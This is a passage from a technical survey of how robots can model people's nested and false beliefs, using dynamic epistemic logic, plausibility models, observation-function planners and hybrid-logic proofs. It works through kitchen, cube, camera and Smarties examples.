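Bolander checks these conditions separately in each world. The simplified rule that Dissing and Bolander give for Pepper checks who is watching only in the actual world, which gives a wrong answer in the earlier story where H watches through the window while the guest, G, moves the cup. H sees G in the actual world, so the rule counts H as an observer in every world, including the one G takes to be actual. G then wrongly comes to believe in the model that H knows about the move. If the conditions are checked world by world, H isn't watching in G's world, and the model correctly predicts that G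 expects H to go to the cupboard. This case doesn't arise for Pepper, because the simplified rule assumes that everyone in the room sees everyone else and that everyone knows about all arrivals and departures. A robot would need the original rule in a house where someone could watch unseen through a window.

### Two right beliefs about the cube, two wrong ones about each other

Dissing and Bolander designed a second-order task on paper, then acted it out in front of Pepper without reprogramming it. Three people, A, B and C, start in the room with a red cube in box 1. A leaves. B moves the cube to box 2 and leaves. C moves it back to box 1. Then A returns, moves it to box 2 and leaves again. The robot represents this as ten actions, since taking a cube out of a box and putting it into another are separate, and ends with four worlds:

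```
                     C (loop)
                 +--------------+
                 | u1 (actual)  |
                 | cube: box 2  |
                 +--------------+
                  /            \
                 A              B
                v                v
  A, C   +--------------+   +--------------+   B, C
 (loop)  | u2           |   | u3           |  (loop)
         | cube: box 2  |   | cube: box 2  |
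         +--------------+   +--------------+
                 \              /
                  B            A
                   v          v
                 +--------------+
                 | u4           |
                 | cube: box 1  |
                 +--------------+
                   A, B, C (loop)
```

A's arrow from u1 leads to u2, where the cube is in box 2, so A is right about the cube. From u2, B's arrow leads to u4, where the cube is in box 1, so A believes that B thinks the cube is in box 1. A makes this mistake because A missed B's move and knows that B missed A's. The right-hand side of the diagram shows B making the same mistake about A. C saw everything, and C's loop at u1 means that C correctly understands both mistakes.

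C moves the cube back, which makes A's outdated belief true again, so A finds the cube where she expects it. If C had left the cube alone, A would have opened an empty box, which this logic cannot handle.

Doubling one world ten times could have produced 1,024 worlds, but only four remain reachable. With those four, the robot can answer questions about three people's beliefs at any depth of nesting, whereas separate records needed 14 descriptions to reach depth three. The diagram grows with the number of actions that only some people see, not with the depth of the question.

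### The trial

Fifty people unfamiliar with the robot acted out the first-order task in pairs, with one person leaving and the other moving the cube. The 25 runs took place in different rooms and under different lighting. The robot identified the false belief in all 25. In most runs, though, it missed at least one action, usually because someone had moved a cube too fast and the blurred image hid the printed marker that identified it. A participant then had to repeat the action. Updates and answers ran in real time, at 50 Hz.

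The perfect score is better evidence about the software than about how the robot would perform in a kitchen. The experimenters made sure that the robot registered every action, so the logic received correct input, and anyone can work out on paper what it returns for correct input. Fewer than half the runs went through without a repeat, even with two depth cameras on tripods beside the robot and markers on every cube and box. People at home won't repeat an action because the robot missed it.

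### When to speak

The robot answers questions with *queries*, which are formulas with a variable in place of a name. The answer is the set of names that make the formula true. In the final state of the moved-cup example, In(cup, x) returns the drawer and $B_H$ In(cup, x) returns the cupboard.

Two further queries decide whether the robot should volunteer anything. If person i says "I have come to pick up object c", the robot evaluates

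$$\text{In}(c,x)\wedge\neg B_i\,\text{In}(c,x),$$

which returns the object's location only if i doesn't believe it is there. For H and the cup it returns the drawer, and the robot says so. If H had watched the move, it would return nothing and the robot would stay silent. Silence matters too: in a 2020 talk, Dissing and Bolander quoted a hospital worker who threatened to kick a delivery robot in the camera if it announced its arrival once more.

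The other query covers people who reach without speaking. When i's hand comes near box b, the robot looks for anything that i wrongly believes to be inside:

$$\neg\text{In}(x,b)\wedge B_i\,\text{In}(x,b).$$

If H reaches for the cupboard, the robot says that if H is looking for the cup, the cup is now in the drawer. It would say this even if H wanted a plate. The robot has no model of what people want beyond these two cues, and Dissing and Bolander call their examples of helpful announcements quite restrictive.

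In a demonstration during the talk, two people start in the room, then one leaves and the other rearranges the cubes. When the person who stayed says "I want two cubes in the same box", the robot does nothing. When the person who left comes back and says the same words, the robot replies that this is already true.

Neither query has to deal with an agent who is unsure, because Pepper's diagrams contain none. Bolander notes that if every agent starts with one arrow out of each world, this remains true under his actions after any sequence of moves, arrivals and departures. An agent with a single arrow out of each world believes every statement to be either true or false, so H is modelled as believing that there is no spoon in the drawer. The diagrams cannot represent an H who knows that R has tidied up but doesn't know where things went.

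Possible worlds can represent doubt if the modeller starts with enough of them. In an example from *An Epistemic Human-Aware Task Planner which Anticipates Human Beliefs and Decisions* (2024), a person comes back into the room not knowing which of two opaque boxes holds the red cube. The planner represents this as two worlds the person can't tell apart.

### The empty cupboard

Dissing and Bolander name two main limits. One is that they assume the robot is right about the world. Its diagram has a single actual world, so if someone moves the cup to the dishwasher while R is charging, R will confidently direct H to the drawer. *Parameterized Complexity Results for a Model of Theory of Mind* (2016), which formulates tasks like this one as a general computational problem, allows several worlds to be marked as actual to represent an observer's uncertainty. R could then say "the drawer or the dishwasher",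 but only if it had suspected the move.

The more serious limit is that people can't recover from a false belief. Suppose H opens the cupboard while R watches, and finds it empty. Both learn ¬In(cup, cupboard). The standard way to add a truthful observation is to delete every world in which it is false. That deletes w2, the only world H's arrow led to:

```
     R
    (loop)
  +-------------------+
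  | w1 (actual)       |
  | cup in drawer     |       (H has no arrows)
  +-------------------+
```

With no arrows, H believes everything, so the query $B_H$ In(cup, x) returns every container in the kitchen. Telling H where the cup is has the same effect. Bolander points out that if Anne announces where the marble is, and the model treats this as a standard truthful announcement, Sally's beliefs become inconsistent. So when the robot uses its queries to choose what to tell H, it can't compute how H's beliefs will change.

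Treating the discovery as a change in the world, with the action $H: -\text{In(cup, cupboard)}$, keeps H's beliefs consistent but removes the cup's only location in w2, so H now believes that the cup isn't anywhere.

The problem can arise even with ordinary moves. If H comes back, still believing the cup is in the cupboard, and watches R move it from the drawer to the table, the update leaves H believing that the cup is both in the cupboard and on the table. A single record makes the same error. Dissing and Bolander state that their robot, if it perceives everything correctly, will provably pass any false-belief task made up of the actions it supports. This story uses only those actions, but the update rule as they give it produces the wrong result, so the claim should exclude stories in which someone sees evidence of their own mistake.

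### Ranking the worlds

The repair is to stop treating the alternatives to a belief as impossible. In a *plausibility model*, each agent i has a range of worlds it can't rule out and a ranking of them from most to least plausible. Agent i believes φ if φ is true in the most plausible worlds in the range. The model also gives *conditional beliefs*, written $B_i^\psi\varphi$: what i would believe on learning ψ. In the notation of Zhang and Williams (2023), in *Adaptation and Communication in Human-Robot Teaming to Handle Discrepancies in Agents' Beliefs*, with $[\varphi]$ for the set of worlds where φ is true and $cc_i(w)$ for i's range at w,

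$$w\models B_i^{\psi}\varphi\quad\text{exactly when}\quad \min\nolimits_i\big([\psi]\cap cc_i(w)\big)\subseteq[\varphi],$$

where $\min_i$ picks out the worlds that i finds most plausible. If ψ is something trivially true, this is ordinary belief.

The model for the moved cup keeps w1 (drawer) and w2 (cupboard) and adds w3, where the cup is on the table. R can tell all three worlds apart. H can't rule any of them out, but ranks w2 first and w1 and w3 equal second. Before opening the cupboard, H believes that the cup is in it, because that is true in w2. Seeing the empty shelf eliminates w2, leaving w1 and w3, so H now believes that the cup is either in the drawer or on the table. In both of these worlds R knows where the cup is, so H also believes that R knows. R can therefore expect H to turn round and ask.

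The model needs the third world because with only w1 and w2, H would find the cupboard empty and immediately conclude that the cup was in the drawer. Van Benthem and Smets (2015), in *Dynamic Logics of Belief Change*, use a similar example to show why modeling a mistaken agent takes more than plain arrows. Two worlds are enough for that purpose, but a robot predicting a real search has to include every place the person might try next, in the order the person would try them.

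The ranking comes from the same kind of update as before. *A Qualitative Theory of Dynamic Interactive Belief Revision* (Baltag and Smets, 2008) ranks the events in an action as well as the worlds in a state. When R moves the cup in H's absence, H considers three events possible: nothing happened, R moved the cup to the drawer, or R moved it to the table. H finds the first most plausible but doesn't rule out the others, whereas Pepper's rule makes H certain that nothing happened. The update ranks the resulting worlds by event first and uses the old ranking of worlds only to break ties, so new information takes priority over prior belief.

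R can also handle uncertain information. If a neighbour phones to say that the cup is in the drawer, R can move the drawer worlds to the top of H's ranking without deleting the others, so H can still return to them if the neighbour turns out to be wrong. Van Benthem and Smets call this soft information, whereas looking into the cupboard gives hard information.

An unseen action with three possible events can triple the number of possible worlds, so ten such actions could turn one world into 59,049 before the program merges duplicates. Someone also has to decide which events each person would consider and how to rank them. Some engineers use a much smaller state instead. In *Higher Order Reasoning for Collaborative Communicationless Mobile Robot Operations* (2026), robots that can't talk to each other search an area for a task. Each robot's epistemic state has one yes-or-no entry per teammate,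 recording whether the robot believes that teammate has found the task.

Zhang and Williams apply plausibility models to beliefs about plans. In their example, a robot fetches a mug or a glass while a person gets coffee or juice, and only the robot knows that coffee must go in the mug and juice in the glass. Each world contains a set of constraints rather than a set of facts. The person finds the world without the robot's constraint more plausible but hasn't ruled out the other, so the robot can change the person's mind by explaining the constraint, without making their beliefs inconsistent. The robot can also wait to see which drink the person picks and then fetch the right container. The system assumes that everyone observes every action, so it would have to be extended to handle a cup that moves while someone is out of the room.

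### One person's correction, everyone's diagram

Rankings work if the modeller supplies them in advance. A robot that has only an ordinary diagram with arrows needs another principle for redrawing it when H's belief turns out to be false. Thielscher and Son (2026) say in *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems (Extended Version)* that no established theory covers this.

Thielscher and Son start from the standard theory of belief revision for a single agent, which Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson published in 1985. Its postulates require, among other things, that the agent accept the new belief, that the result be consistent if the new belief is, and that the agent keep all its old beliefs if the new one doesn't contradict them. Thielscher and Son restate these postulates for a shared diagram and show that a simple method, *full-meet revision*, satisfies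 them all. If the new belief is consistent with the old ones, the method adds it. Otherwise, it discards the whole diagram, starts from one in which nobody believes anything except logical truths, and adds the new belief to that.

In the kitchen example, H learns that the cup is in the drawer, which contradicts what H believed. Full-meet revision gives H the new belief but erases R's beliefs, so R no longer knows where the cup is, even though R put it in the drawer. Thielscher and Son call the method too drastic for practical use. It still satisfies the restated postulates, which are weak because they protect bystanders' beliefs only when the new information is compatible with what the person learning it already believed.

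The more refined method takes the worlds that H considered possible and changes each one just enough to make the new fact true. R keeps its beliefs about the cup, but it also keeps its beliefs about H, because the method assumes that the other agents believe nothing has happened. This works if H finds the cup while alone, but R will still expect H to try the cupboard even if R is standing beside H at the time.

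Both methods apply only to new beliefs about physical facts. For beliefs about beliefs, van Benthem and Smets raise a difficulty with requiring an agent to accept what it learns. Suppose R tells H the entire content of its query: "The cup is in the drawer and you don't believe it is." The sentence is true when R says it, but it becomes false once H believes that the cup is in the drawer. A rule that made H believe the whole sentence would therefore replace H's old false belief with a new one.

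### Present but not paying attention

Pepper assumes that anyone in the room notices everything. *Attention! Dynamic Epistemic Logic Models of (In)attentive Agents* (Belardinelli and Bolander, 2023) extends the logic to cover people who miss things in front of them. In the paper's example, a robot assists a doctor in a rescue team. A fire breaks out, but the doctor is too absorbed to notice. The robot represents her as falsely believing that there is no fire, which gives it a reason to tell her.

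Their model makes attention specific to particular facts, and its size grows quickly. If an event reveals two facts, the model needs a separate event for each combination of what was revealed and who attended to which part, which makes 25 events for two agents and 1,089 for five. *A Logic of General Attention Using Edge-Conditioned Event Models (Extended Version)* (Belardinelli, Bolander and Watzl, 2025) reduces this to four events for any number of agents by developing Bolander's idea of putting conditions on the arrows between events. One event stands for taking in both facts, one for each fact alone, and one for neither. Who takes in what depends on the state.

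In Belardinelli and colleagues' running example, an AI agent monitors a hiring process in which Ann is about to read an applicant's CV. Ann pays attention to publications but not to contributions to diversity, and she believes that she attends to everything. If the CV shows both, she learns about the publications and wrongly concludes that the CV doesn't mention diversity. The AI agent knows that Ann overestimates her attention but doesn't know which parts she skips. Agents can also attend to what others believe or attend to, so the logic can describe a case where Ann listens to one candidate on a topic and ignores another who says the same thing.

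## Computing the human's view as a function of what they have seen

A possible-worlds diagram represents H's viewpoint as a set of alternatives, and unseen actions can multiply them. In *Planning with Perspectives*, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2022) store much less by having R keep a single description of the kitchen. R works out H's viewpoint only when a question about H comes up, using a function that removes whatever H can't see from that description. They designed this method for *planners*, programs that search for a sequence of actions leading to a goal. A planner may examine thousands of candidate situations, so the amount of computation each one takes matters.

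They write a state as a set of values for variables instead of a set of facts. After R has moved the cup and H has returned, the state is

$$s=\{\text{cup}=\text{drawer},\ \text{H}=\text{kitchen},\ \text{R}=\text{kitchen}\}.$$

A variable has at most one value, so the cup can't be in two places at once. Separate records and Pepper's diagrams both allowed that error. A state can also be *partial*, with no value for some variables.

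### What an agent can see

An *observation function* $O_i$ takes a state and returns the part of it that agent i can see. It has to meet three conditions:

$$\begin{aligned}&O_i(s)\subseteq s\\&O_i(O_i(s))=O_i(s)\\&\text{if } s\subseteq s'\text{, then } O_i(s)\subseteq O_i(s').\end{aligned}$$

The first line means that the function returns part of the state and adds nothing, so an agent sees only true values. The second line means that applying the function a second time changes nothing, so H's view contains everything H needs to have that view. The third line means that adding to the state never reduces what an agent sees.

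This last condition affects how a programmer writes the visibility test. Suppose the test is that H sees the cup unless a tray is in the way. If a partial state doesn't give the tray's position, H sees the cup. Adding the tray's position can then hide the cup, which breaks the condition. The test should instead be that H sees the cup only if the state gives the tray's position and the tray is out of the way.

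Knowledge follows from sight. Write $S_i\varphi$ for "i sees whether φ", meaning that what i sees is enough to settle whether φ is true. Then

$$K_i\varphi\ \leftrightarrow\ \varphi\wedge S_i\varphi,$$

so i knows φ exactly when φ is true and i sees whether it is. Cooper, Herzig and others proposed this link in 2016 for simple yes-or-no facts, and Hu and colleagues extended it to variables with any range of values, including continuous ones such as positions and angles. "Seeing" can also mean hearing or reading, if the programmer writes the observation function that way. A phone call can therefore make a variable visible to H.

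### Cameras in a plane

*Big Brother Logic* (Gasquet, Goranko and Schwarzentruber, 2014) is a geometric example in which the agents are cameras on a plane. Each camera $i$ has a fixed position, a direction it faces and a viewing angle $\alpha_i$. It sees an object if the direction to the object is within $\alpha_i/2$ of the direction it faces. The cameras are transparent, so nothing blocks their view.

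In an example from Hu and colleagues, two cameras with 60° viewing angles face each other:

```
                        b4 (2.1, 1.9)

  b1        a1 -->      b2      <-- a2        b3
 (-2.1)     (0)        (2.1)       (4.2)     (6.2)
```

Camera a1 sees a2, b2 and b3, and a2 sees a1, b2 and b1. Neither sees b4, because each camera sees only 30° to either side and b4 is about 42° off the line between them. To find what a1 can tell about a2's view, a program applies a2's function to a1's view, computing $O_{a2}(O_{a1}(s))$. The result contains the two cameras and b2. Each further level of nesting removes variables or leaves the view unchanged.

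The same functions can compute *common knowledge*, where everyone knows something, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. The program keeps only the variables that every agent sees, applies the observation functions to those, and repeats until a round removes no more variables. A state with n variables needs at most n rounds. Here a1 and a2 have common knowledge of b2, since both see it and they see each other.

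*What you get is what you see* (Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, 2019), an earlier version of the work, includes an example in which camera a1 is turned 180°. Both cameras now see b1, so both know about it. But a1 no longer sees a2, so the first round removes a2 from the shared view. A camera missing from a view can't see anything in that view, so the second round leaves nothing, and the cameras have no common knowledge.

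### Adding memory

This kind of knowledge lasts only while the person is looking. When H comes back to a kitchen where every door is shut, H sees no cup and so knows nothing about where it is, which leaves R with no basis for a prediction.

In 2023, Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky, in *Planning with Multi-agent Belief Using Justified Perspectives*, added belief. Their idea is that people believe what they last saw until they see otherwise. The function that computes this, $f_i$, takes a whole history $\vec s=[s_0,\dots,s_n]$ and returns the history as agent i believes it to have been. For each variable v and each time t, it finds the last time up to t at which i saw v and takes the value e that v had then. Hu, Miller and Lipovetzky (2024), in *Where Common Knowledge Cannot Be Formed, Common Belief Can*, which appeared at the AAAI conference in 2026, use a version that also compares this memory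 with what i can see now:

$$f_i(\vec s)_t(v)=\begin{cases}e&\text{if } s_t(v)=e\ \text{ or }\ v\notin O_i(s_t[v{:=}e])\\ \text{none}&\text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

Here $s_t[v{:=}e]$ is the state at time t with v's value changed to e. The condition checks whether i would see v if the remembered value were still correct. If so, and v's actual value is different, the memory must be out of date, and v gets no value. Agent i believes φ when φ is true at the last step of $f_i(\vec s)$.

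Modeling the moved cup requires three time steps and one extra variable for which container is open. A person sees the cup if they are in the kitchen and the cup's container is open. People in the kitchen also see who else is there.

| | Time 0 | Time 1 | Time 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event | H puts the cup away | R moves the cup | H returns |
| In the kitchen | H, R | R | H, R |
| Open | cupboard | drawer | nothing |
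| Cup's real place | cupboard | drawer | drawer |
| R's view, $f_R(\vec s)$ | cupboard | drawer | drawer |
| H's view, $f_H(\vec s)$ | cupboard | cupboard | cupboard |

At time 0, H sees the cup in the cupboard. At time 1, the remembered value is "cupboard" and the real one is "drawer", but H is outside and wouldn't see the cup in either place, so the memory doesn't change. At time 2, H is back but the cupboard is shut, so the memory still doesn't change, and R predicts that H will go to the cupboard. If H had stayed to watch, the last row would read cupboard, drawer, drawer.

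To find R's view of H's view of R, start with R's own view and apply the function twice more, first for H and then for R:

$$f_R\big(f_H(f_R(\vec s))\big).$$

R saw everything that happened, so $f_H(f_R(\vec s))$ has the cup in the cupboard at all three times, as in the last row of the table. In that imagined history, R is in the kitchen throughout and sees the cup go into the cupboard, where it stays. Applying $f_R$ to this history therefore still puts the cup in the cupboard at all three times. R concludes that H thinks R also believes the cup is in the cupboard, as in the possible-worlds diagram.

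These functions also give the right answer in the story where H watches through the window while the guest, G, moves the cup. G's view has the cup in the drawer but no value for H's location, because G can see that H isn't in the kitchen and G hasn't noticed the window. Applying $f_H$ to that view gives an H who saw nothing after leaving, so G expects H to go to the cupboard. The simplified rule on Pepper got this wrong. Here each nested function takes the previous person's view as input, so it uses that person's beliefs about who was watching.

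R doesn't have to store any of these views. It keeps one history and computes the rest when it needs them. With d levels of nesting, |V| variables and a history of length |s|, Hu and colleagues put the time at no worse than proportional to

$$d\cdot|V|^2\cdot|s|^3.$$

This grows only in proportion to the depth, unlike the number of separate records.

### Opening the cupboard and shutting it again

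Comparing remembered values with what H currently sees handles a case that neither separate records nor Pepper's diagrams could. At time 3, H opens the cupboard and finds it empty. H's remembered value for the cup is "cupboard", but H would see the cup if it were there, so H's view no longer has a value for it. H's other beliefs are unaffected, and R can expect H to start searching. The 2023 version had no such check, so H would still believe that the cup was in the cupboard while looking at the empty shelf.

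The repair works only while the door is open. Suppose H shuts the cupboard at time 4. H last saw the cup at time 0, so the remembered value is still "cupboard". With the door shut, H wouldn't see the cup even if it were inside, so what H sees no longer contradicts the memory and the old belief returns. R would then predict that H opens the same cupboard again. This happens because the function doesn't record that H has looked somewhere and found nothing.

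### Filling gaps in another person's view

Views have gaps, which complicates nesting. R may have seen H look into the drawer when R couldn't see inside it. R then knows that H learned what the drawer contained but has to guess what that was. Hu and colleagues use the latest value R had seen by the time H looked or, if there is none, the earliest value R learned afterwards.

One of their examples has two agents, a and b, and a coin in a box. Agent a looks into the box, then looks away. Agent b then looks and sees heads, and the coin flips to tails while b is watching. Because b had not seen the coin when a looked, b goes by the first value it saw afterwards, heads, and so correctly believes that a believes the coin is heads.

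The rule can also make an agent too sure. In another of their problems, both agents see heads, and then b stops looking. The coin flips to tails while a is still watching. Then a stops looking, and b looks again and sees tails. By the rule, b believes that a still thinks the coin is heads, because heads was the latest value b had seen when a stopped looking. But b can't tell whether the coin flipped before or after a stopped looking, so b should be unsure what a thinks. Hu and colleagues considered other rules, such as taking the value closest in time or forgetting values after a while, and they accept that no choice handles every case.

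The two papers differ slightly in how they treat people who have never looked. In the 2023 paper, the search for a later value applies only if the person has looked at least once. The 2024 formula omits this condition, so taken literally, it implies that someone who has never looked believes the variable has its starting value. H would then have a belief about the spoon in the drawer without ever having seen it. The 2024 paper's worked example keeps the condition, so the omission looks like a mistake.

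### True, false and unknown

A partial state makes it harder to say which statements are true. If the cup's location has no value in H's view, "the cup is in the drawer" could be treated as false or as unsettled. An exact method fills in the missing variables in every possible way and counts a statement as settled only if it has the same truth value each time. With ten unseen objects and five possible places for each, the method has to check 5¹⁰, or almost ten million, combinations.

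Hu and colleagues avoid this with three truth values: 1 for true, 0 for false and ½ for unknown. A statement about a missing variable gets ½. Writing T[φ] for the value of φ, the rules for "not", "and" and "or" are

$$T[\neg\varphi]=1-T[\varphi],\quad T[\varphi\wedge\psi]=\min(T[\varphi],T[\psi]),\quad T[\varphi\vee\psi]=\max(T[\varphi],T[\psi]).$$

A program can work these out in a single pass through the formula, but some statements with a definite answer come out as unknown. "The cup is in the drawer or it isn't" is true wherever the cup is, yet when the cup's location has no value, both halves get ½, so the whole statement does too. Hu and colleagues accept this because planning goals rarely contain statements that are true or false by logic alone.

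The camera example shows a more important loss. Suppose b1 displays a number. Camera a1 can't see it, but everyone knows where the objects are, so a1 can work out that a2 sees it. Hu and colleagues say that a1 knows this, and the exact method gives the same result. With three values, however, "a2 sees b1's number" gets ½ in a1's view because the number is missing from that view, and "a1 sees whether a2 sees b1's number" therefore gets 0. This is a counterexample to the 2022 paper's theorem that the two methods agree for a class of formulas that includes nested seeing.

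The same thing can happen in the kitchen when H watches R look into a drawer that H can't see into. H should conclude that R now knows what is in the drawer, but under the three-valued rules for knowledge, H doesn't know that R knows. The rules for belief avoid the problem by giving each missing variable a placeholder value, "none", before computing a view. Hu and colleagues point out this difference in a similar case, in which an agent who watches another look into a box believes that the other sees the contents but doesn't count as knowing it.

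### In one of two places

Suppose H knows that R has tidied up, and thinks the cup is in either the drawer or the cupboard. The formula for this is easy to write:

$$B_H(\text{cup}=\text{drawer}\ \vee\ \text{cup}=\text{cupboard}).$$

H's view has one value for the cup or none, so no view makes the formula "H believes the cup is in the drawer or the cupboard" true while leaving H undecided between the two. If the value is "cupboard", the formula is true, but so is the stronger claim that H believes the cup is in the cupboard. If there is no value, each disjunct gets the truth value ½, and so does the disjunction. The exact method tries every place the cup could be, so it makes the formula true for an undecided H only if the drawer and the cupboard are the only places in the model.

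Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their model can evaluate queries about such alternatives but can't store them. Their workaround is to replace the single variable for the cup's place with a yes-or-no variable for each place, plus a rule that the cup is in exactly one of them. If H's view has "no" for the table and no value for the drawer or the cupboard, it follows that the cup is in one of those two.

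Splitting the variable also solves the problem of the cupboard door. When H finds the cupboard empty, H sees that the variable for "in the cupboard" is "no" and remembers this after the door shuts. But if H saw before leaving that the drawer was empty, H's view still has "no" for the drawer too, and with enough such memories H would believe that the cup isn't anywhere.

Hu and colleagues warn that splitting variables gives up some of the method's speed and its support for continuous values. Splitting variables also treats each object separately. If R may have swapped the cup and the plate, H should think that either both have moved or neither has, but a separate list of possible places for each object can't express that link. To express it, the modeller would need one variable for each possible arrangement of the kitchen. Hu and colleagues show that their functions can do this too, but doing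 so brings back the exponential number of possible worlds that the method was meant to avoid.

### Common belief without common knowledge

Hu and colleagues extend the model to groups. A group has a *common belief* in φ if everyone believes φ, everyone believes that everyone believes it, and so on. In the paper's main example, a group forms a common belief even though its members never all see the relevant fact together.

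A box contains the number 2. Agents a and b can look into it, but not at the same time, and each can tell when the other is looking. First a looks, sees 2 and stops. A hidden third party then subtracts 1. Finally b looks and sees 1. They have never seen the number together, so they have no common knowledge of it. Their views at the end are:

| Viewpoint | Number |
|---|---|
| a | 2 |
| b | 1 |
| b, as a sees it | 2 |
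| a, as b sees it | 1 |

Agent a watched b look and thinks the number is still 2, so a believes that b saw 2. Agent b never saw the number while a was looking, so b uses the value it learned later and believes that a saw 1. The agents therefore disagree about the number, and each wrongly thinks the other agrees. More deeply nested beliefs also contain only the values 1 and 2, so a and b have a common belief that the number is less than 3.

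A program can't check infinitely many levels one by one. Instead it starts with the true history and computes every agent's view of it, then every agent's view of each of those views, and continues until the set of views stops changing. In the example this takes three rounds and leaves three different histories. The proven limit is

$$2^{|V|\times|s|}$$

rounds, which for this example, with three variables and five states, is 2¹⁵ or 32,768. In tests on 17 problems with two or four agents, the average number of rounds on the problems involving common belief ranged from 1.65 to 3.50, and no computation took more than five.

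Most of the problems took less than 15 seconds, and the easiest took a hundredth of a second. The hardest, in which four people move between two rooms and share secrets or lie about them, took 152 seconds. The goal is for everyone to believe that everyone believes one person's secret, without this becoming a common belief. The planner found a six-step solution after evaluating beliefs 13,350 times at about 10.6 milliseconds each, so nearly all the time went into computing views. Hu and colleagues knew of no other planner that could handle these problems, so they had nothing to compare the times with.

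The model can also pool a group's beliefs by giving each variable the value from the group's most recent observation of it. H last saw the cup in the cupboard at time 0 and R saw it in the drawer at time 1, so the pooled belief is that it is in the drawer. The lattice of observers described earlier produced a contradiction here because it combined the two beliefs without accounting for when H and R had looked.

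### How it compares with other planners

Before this work, a common way to plan with nested knowledge was *compilation*. A program translates the problem into an ordinary planning problem, with a separate fact for every nested belief that might matter, and then gives it to a standard planner. In 2019, Hu and colleagues compared their method with a planner of this kind by Muise and colleagues. In one set of problems, an agent walks along a corridor of rooms and has to announce a secret where some people will hear it and others won't. These are the results with three agents:

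| Depth of nesting | Facts, Hu and colleagues | Facts, compilation | Seconds, Hu and colleagues | Seconds, compilation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 54 | 0.004 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 13 | 558 | 0.007 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 13 | 18,702 | 0.009 | 29.5 |

Translation took up most of the compiling planner's time. The two methods are not fully comparable, because the compiling planner could represent false beliefs, while the 2019 method handled only knowledge and so could not have represented the moved cup.

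The 2023 version, which does handle false beliefs, had mixed results. On the corridor problem with five agents and five levels of nesting, it took 0.5 seconds, compared with 1,349 for the compiling planner. On a secret-sharing problem with four agents, four goals and only one level of nesting, it took 2,053 seconds, compared with 0.7 for the compiling planner. Hu and colleagues blame their simple search, which tries all short plans before any longer ones. It generated 134,492 candidate situations, while the compiling planner generated 88. Computing a view takes only a few milliseconds, but a planner that does it hundreds of thousands of times is still slow. This hardly matters for a robot that only needs to predict where one person will look, because the robot computes a few views of one actual history.

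### Lies, appearances and things that move

Since an observation function returns only true values, a false belief can come only from an outdated observation or a wrong guess about what someone else saw. This excludes some common sources of error. For example, if a neighbour phones H and lies about where the cup is, the function can't put the false location into H's view. The secret-sharing problems handle lies by changing the value of the secret itself. This works in a puzzle about who believes what, but in a model of a kitchen it would change the cup's actual location. A modeller would instead need a separate variable for what the neighbour said and a rule for when H believes it.

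Appearances raise the same difficulty. Moll and colleagues showed a blue object through a yellow filter, which made it look green. No observation function can return "green" for this object, because its colour in the state is blue. The functions fit Flavell's Level 1, which concerns only whether someone sees a thing. For Level 2, the modeller has to add variables for how each thing looks from each position.

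The memory rule also assumes that things stay as they were when nobody is looking. This works for a cup but not for a robot vacuum cleaner that H saw moving down the hall. *Beyond Static Assumptions* (2026) instead has agents use the values they have seen over time to estimate how a variable has changed since. If H saw the vacuum cleaner at one end of the hall and then halfway along before leaving, R can work out that H expects it to be at the far end.

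## Putting oneself in another's place as a step in a proof

R can also reach its prediction by argument. H saw the cup in the cupboard and has learned nothing since to change that belief, so H still believes it is there. To reason this way, R has to put itself briefly in H's place. *Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in False-Belief Tasks* (Braüner, 2013) formalizes such arguments as proofs in which the perspective shift is a step with its own rule.

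### Statements that depend on who makes them

Each point in Braüner's models is a person, rather than a way things might be, as in a possible-worlds diagram. A formula can therefore be true at one person and false at another. The formula Bφ, with no subscript, means "I believe φ". If p stands for "the cup is in the cupboard", then Bp is true at H and false at R.

*Hybrid logic*, which grew out of the philosopher Arthur Prior's work in the 1960s, adds names to such models. A *nominal* is a symbol that is true at exactly one point. The nominal h is true only at H, so it can be read as "I am H". The formula $@_h\varphi$ means that φ holds from H's position, whoever is speaking, so $@_hBp$ means the same as $B_H\,p$ in the earlier notation.

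One rule attaches a name and another removes it:

$$\frac{a\qquad\varphi}{@_a\varphi}\qquad\qquad\frac{a\qquad @_a\varphi}{\varphi}$$

*Hybrid-Logical Reasoning in the Smarties and Sally-Anne Tasks* (Braüner, 2014) illustrates the second rule with this example. From "this is Tokyo" and "in Tokyo, people drive on the left", we can conclude that people drive on the left here.

### Going there and coming back

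The perspective shift itself is a rule named (Term), which Braüner adapts from a proof system that Jerry Seligman devised in the 1990s:

$$\frac{\varphi_1\ \dots\ \varphi_n\qquad\begin{array}{c}[\varphi_1]\dots[\varphi_n]\,[a]\\ \vdots\\ \psi\end{array}}{\psi}\ (\text{Term})$$

The reasoner assumes a, which amounts to pretending to be a, and carries over the statements φ₁ to φₙ. The reasoner derives ψ from these, then ends the pretence and keeps ψ. The square brackets mark assumptions that hold only during the pretence.

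The rule's side condition is that every statement carried in either direction must be a *satisfaction statement*, one that begins with a name, as $@_h\varphi$ does. Such statements have the same truth value at every point, so it doesn't matter who makes them. Someone in Tokyo who is working out what the law forbids in Abu Dhabi can carry over "in Abu Dhabi alcohol is forbidden", but not "people drive on the left".

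In the kitchen, the condition stops R from treating R's beliefs as H's. Let q stand for "the cup is in the drawer". Bq is true at R. If R could use Bq in the pretence without a name, it would become H's "I believe the cup is in the drawer", and R would conclude $@_hBq$ after the pretence. This is the mistake 3-year-olds make. R may use the named version, $@_rBq$, but removing the name requires r, and R has assumed only h during the pretence, so the belief remains R's.

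The lines R derives during the pretence are truths about H, seen from H's position, but they need not be H's thoughts. Only what comes after a B is H's belief. R can even bring facts that H has never heard of into the pretence, because no rule turns a plain truth into a belief.

### The Smarties task

In this test, an experimenter shows a child a tube of Smarties, a brand of sweets, and asks what is in it. The child says "Smarties". The experimenter opens the tube, which contains pencils, and asks what the child's mother would think was inside if she came in and saw the tube. Most children over four say "Smarties", and younger ones say "pencils".

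Let a be the mother, p "there are Smarties in the tube" and D "I deduce that". Braüner assumes that people believe what they deduce, so Dφ → Bφ. The proof is:

```
1  @a D p          premise: she deduces it from the tube
   | 2  a          assumption: I am the mother
   | 3  D p        from 1 and 2
   | 4  B p        from 3: deducing gives belief
   | 5  @a B p     from 2 and 4
6  @a B p          (Term)
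```

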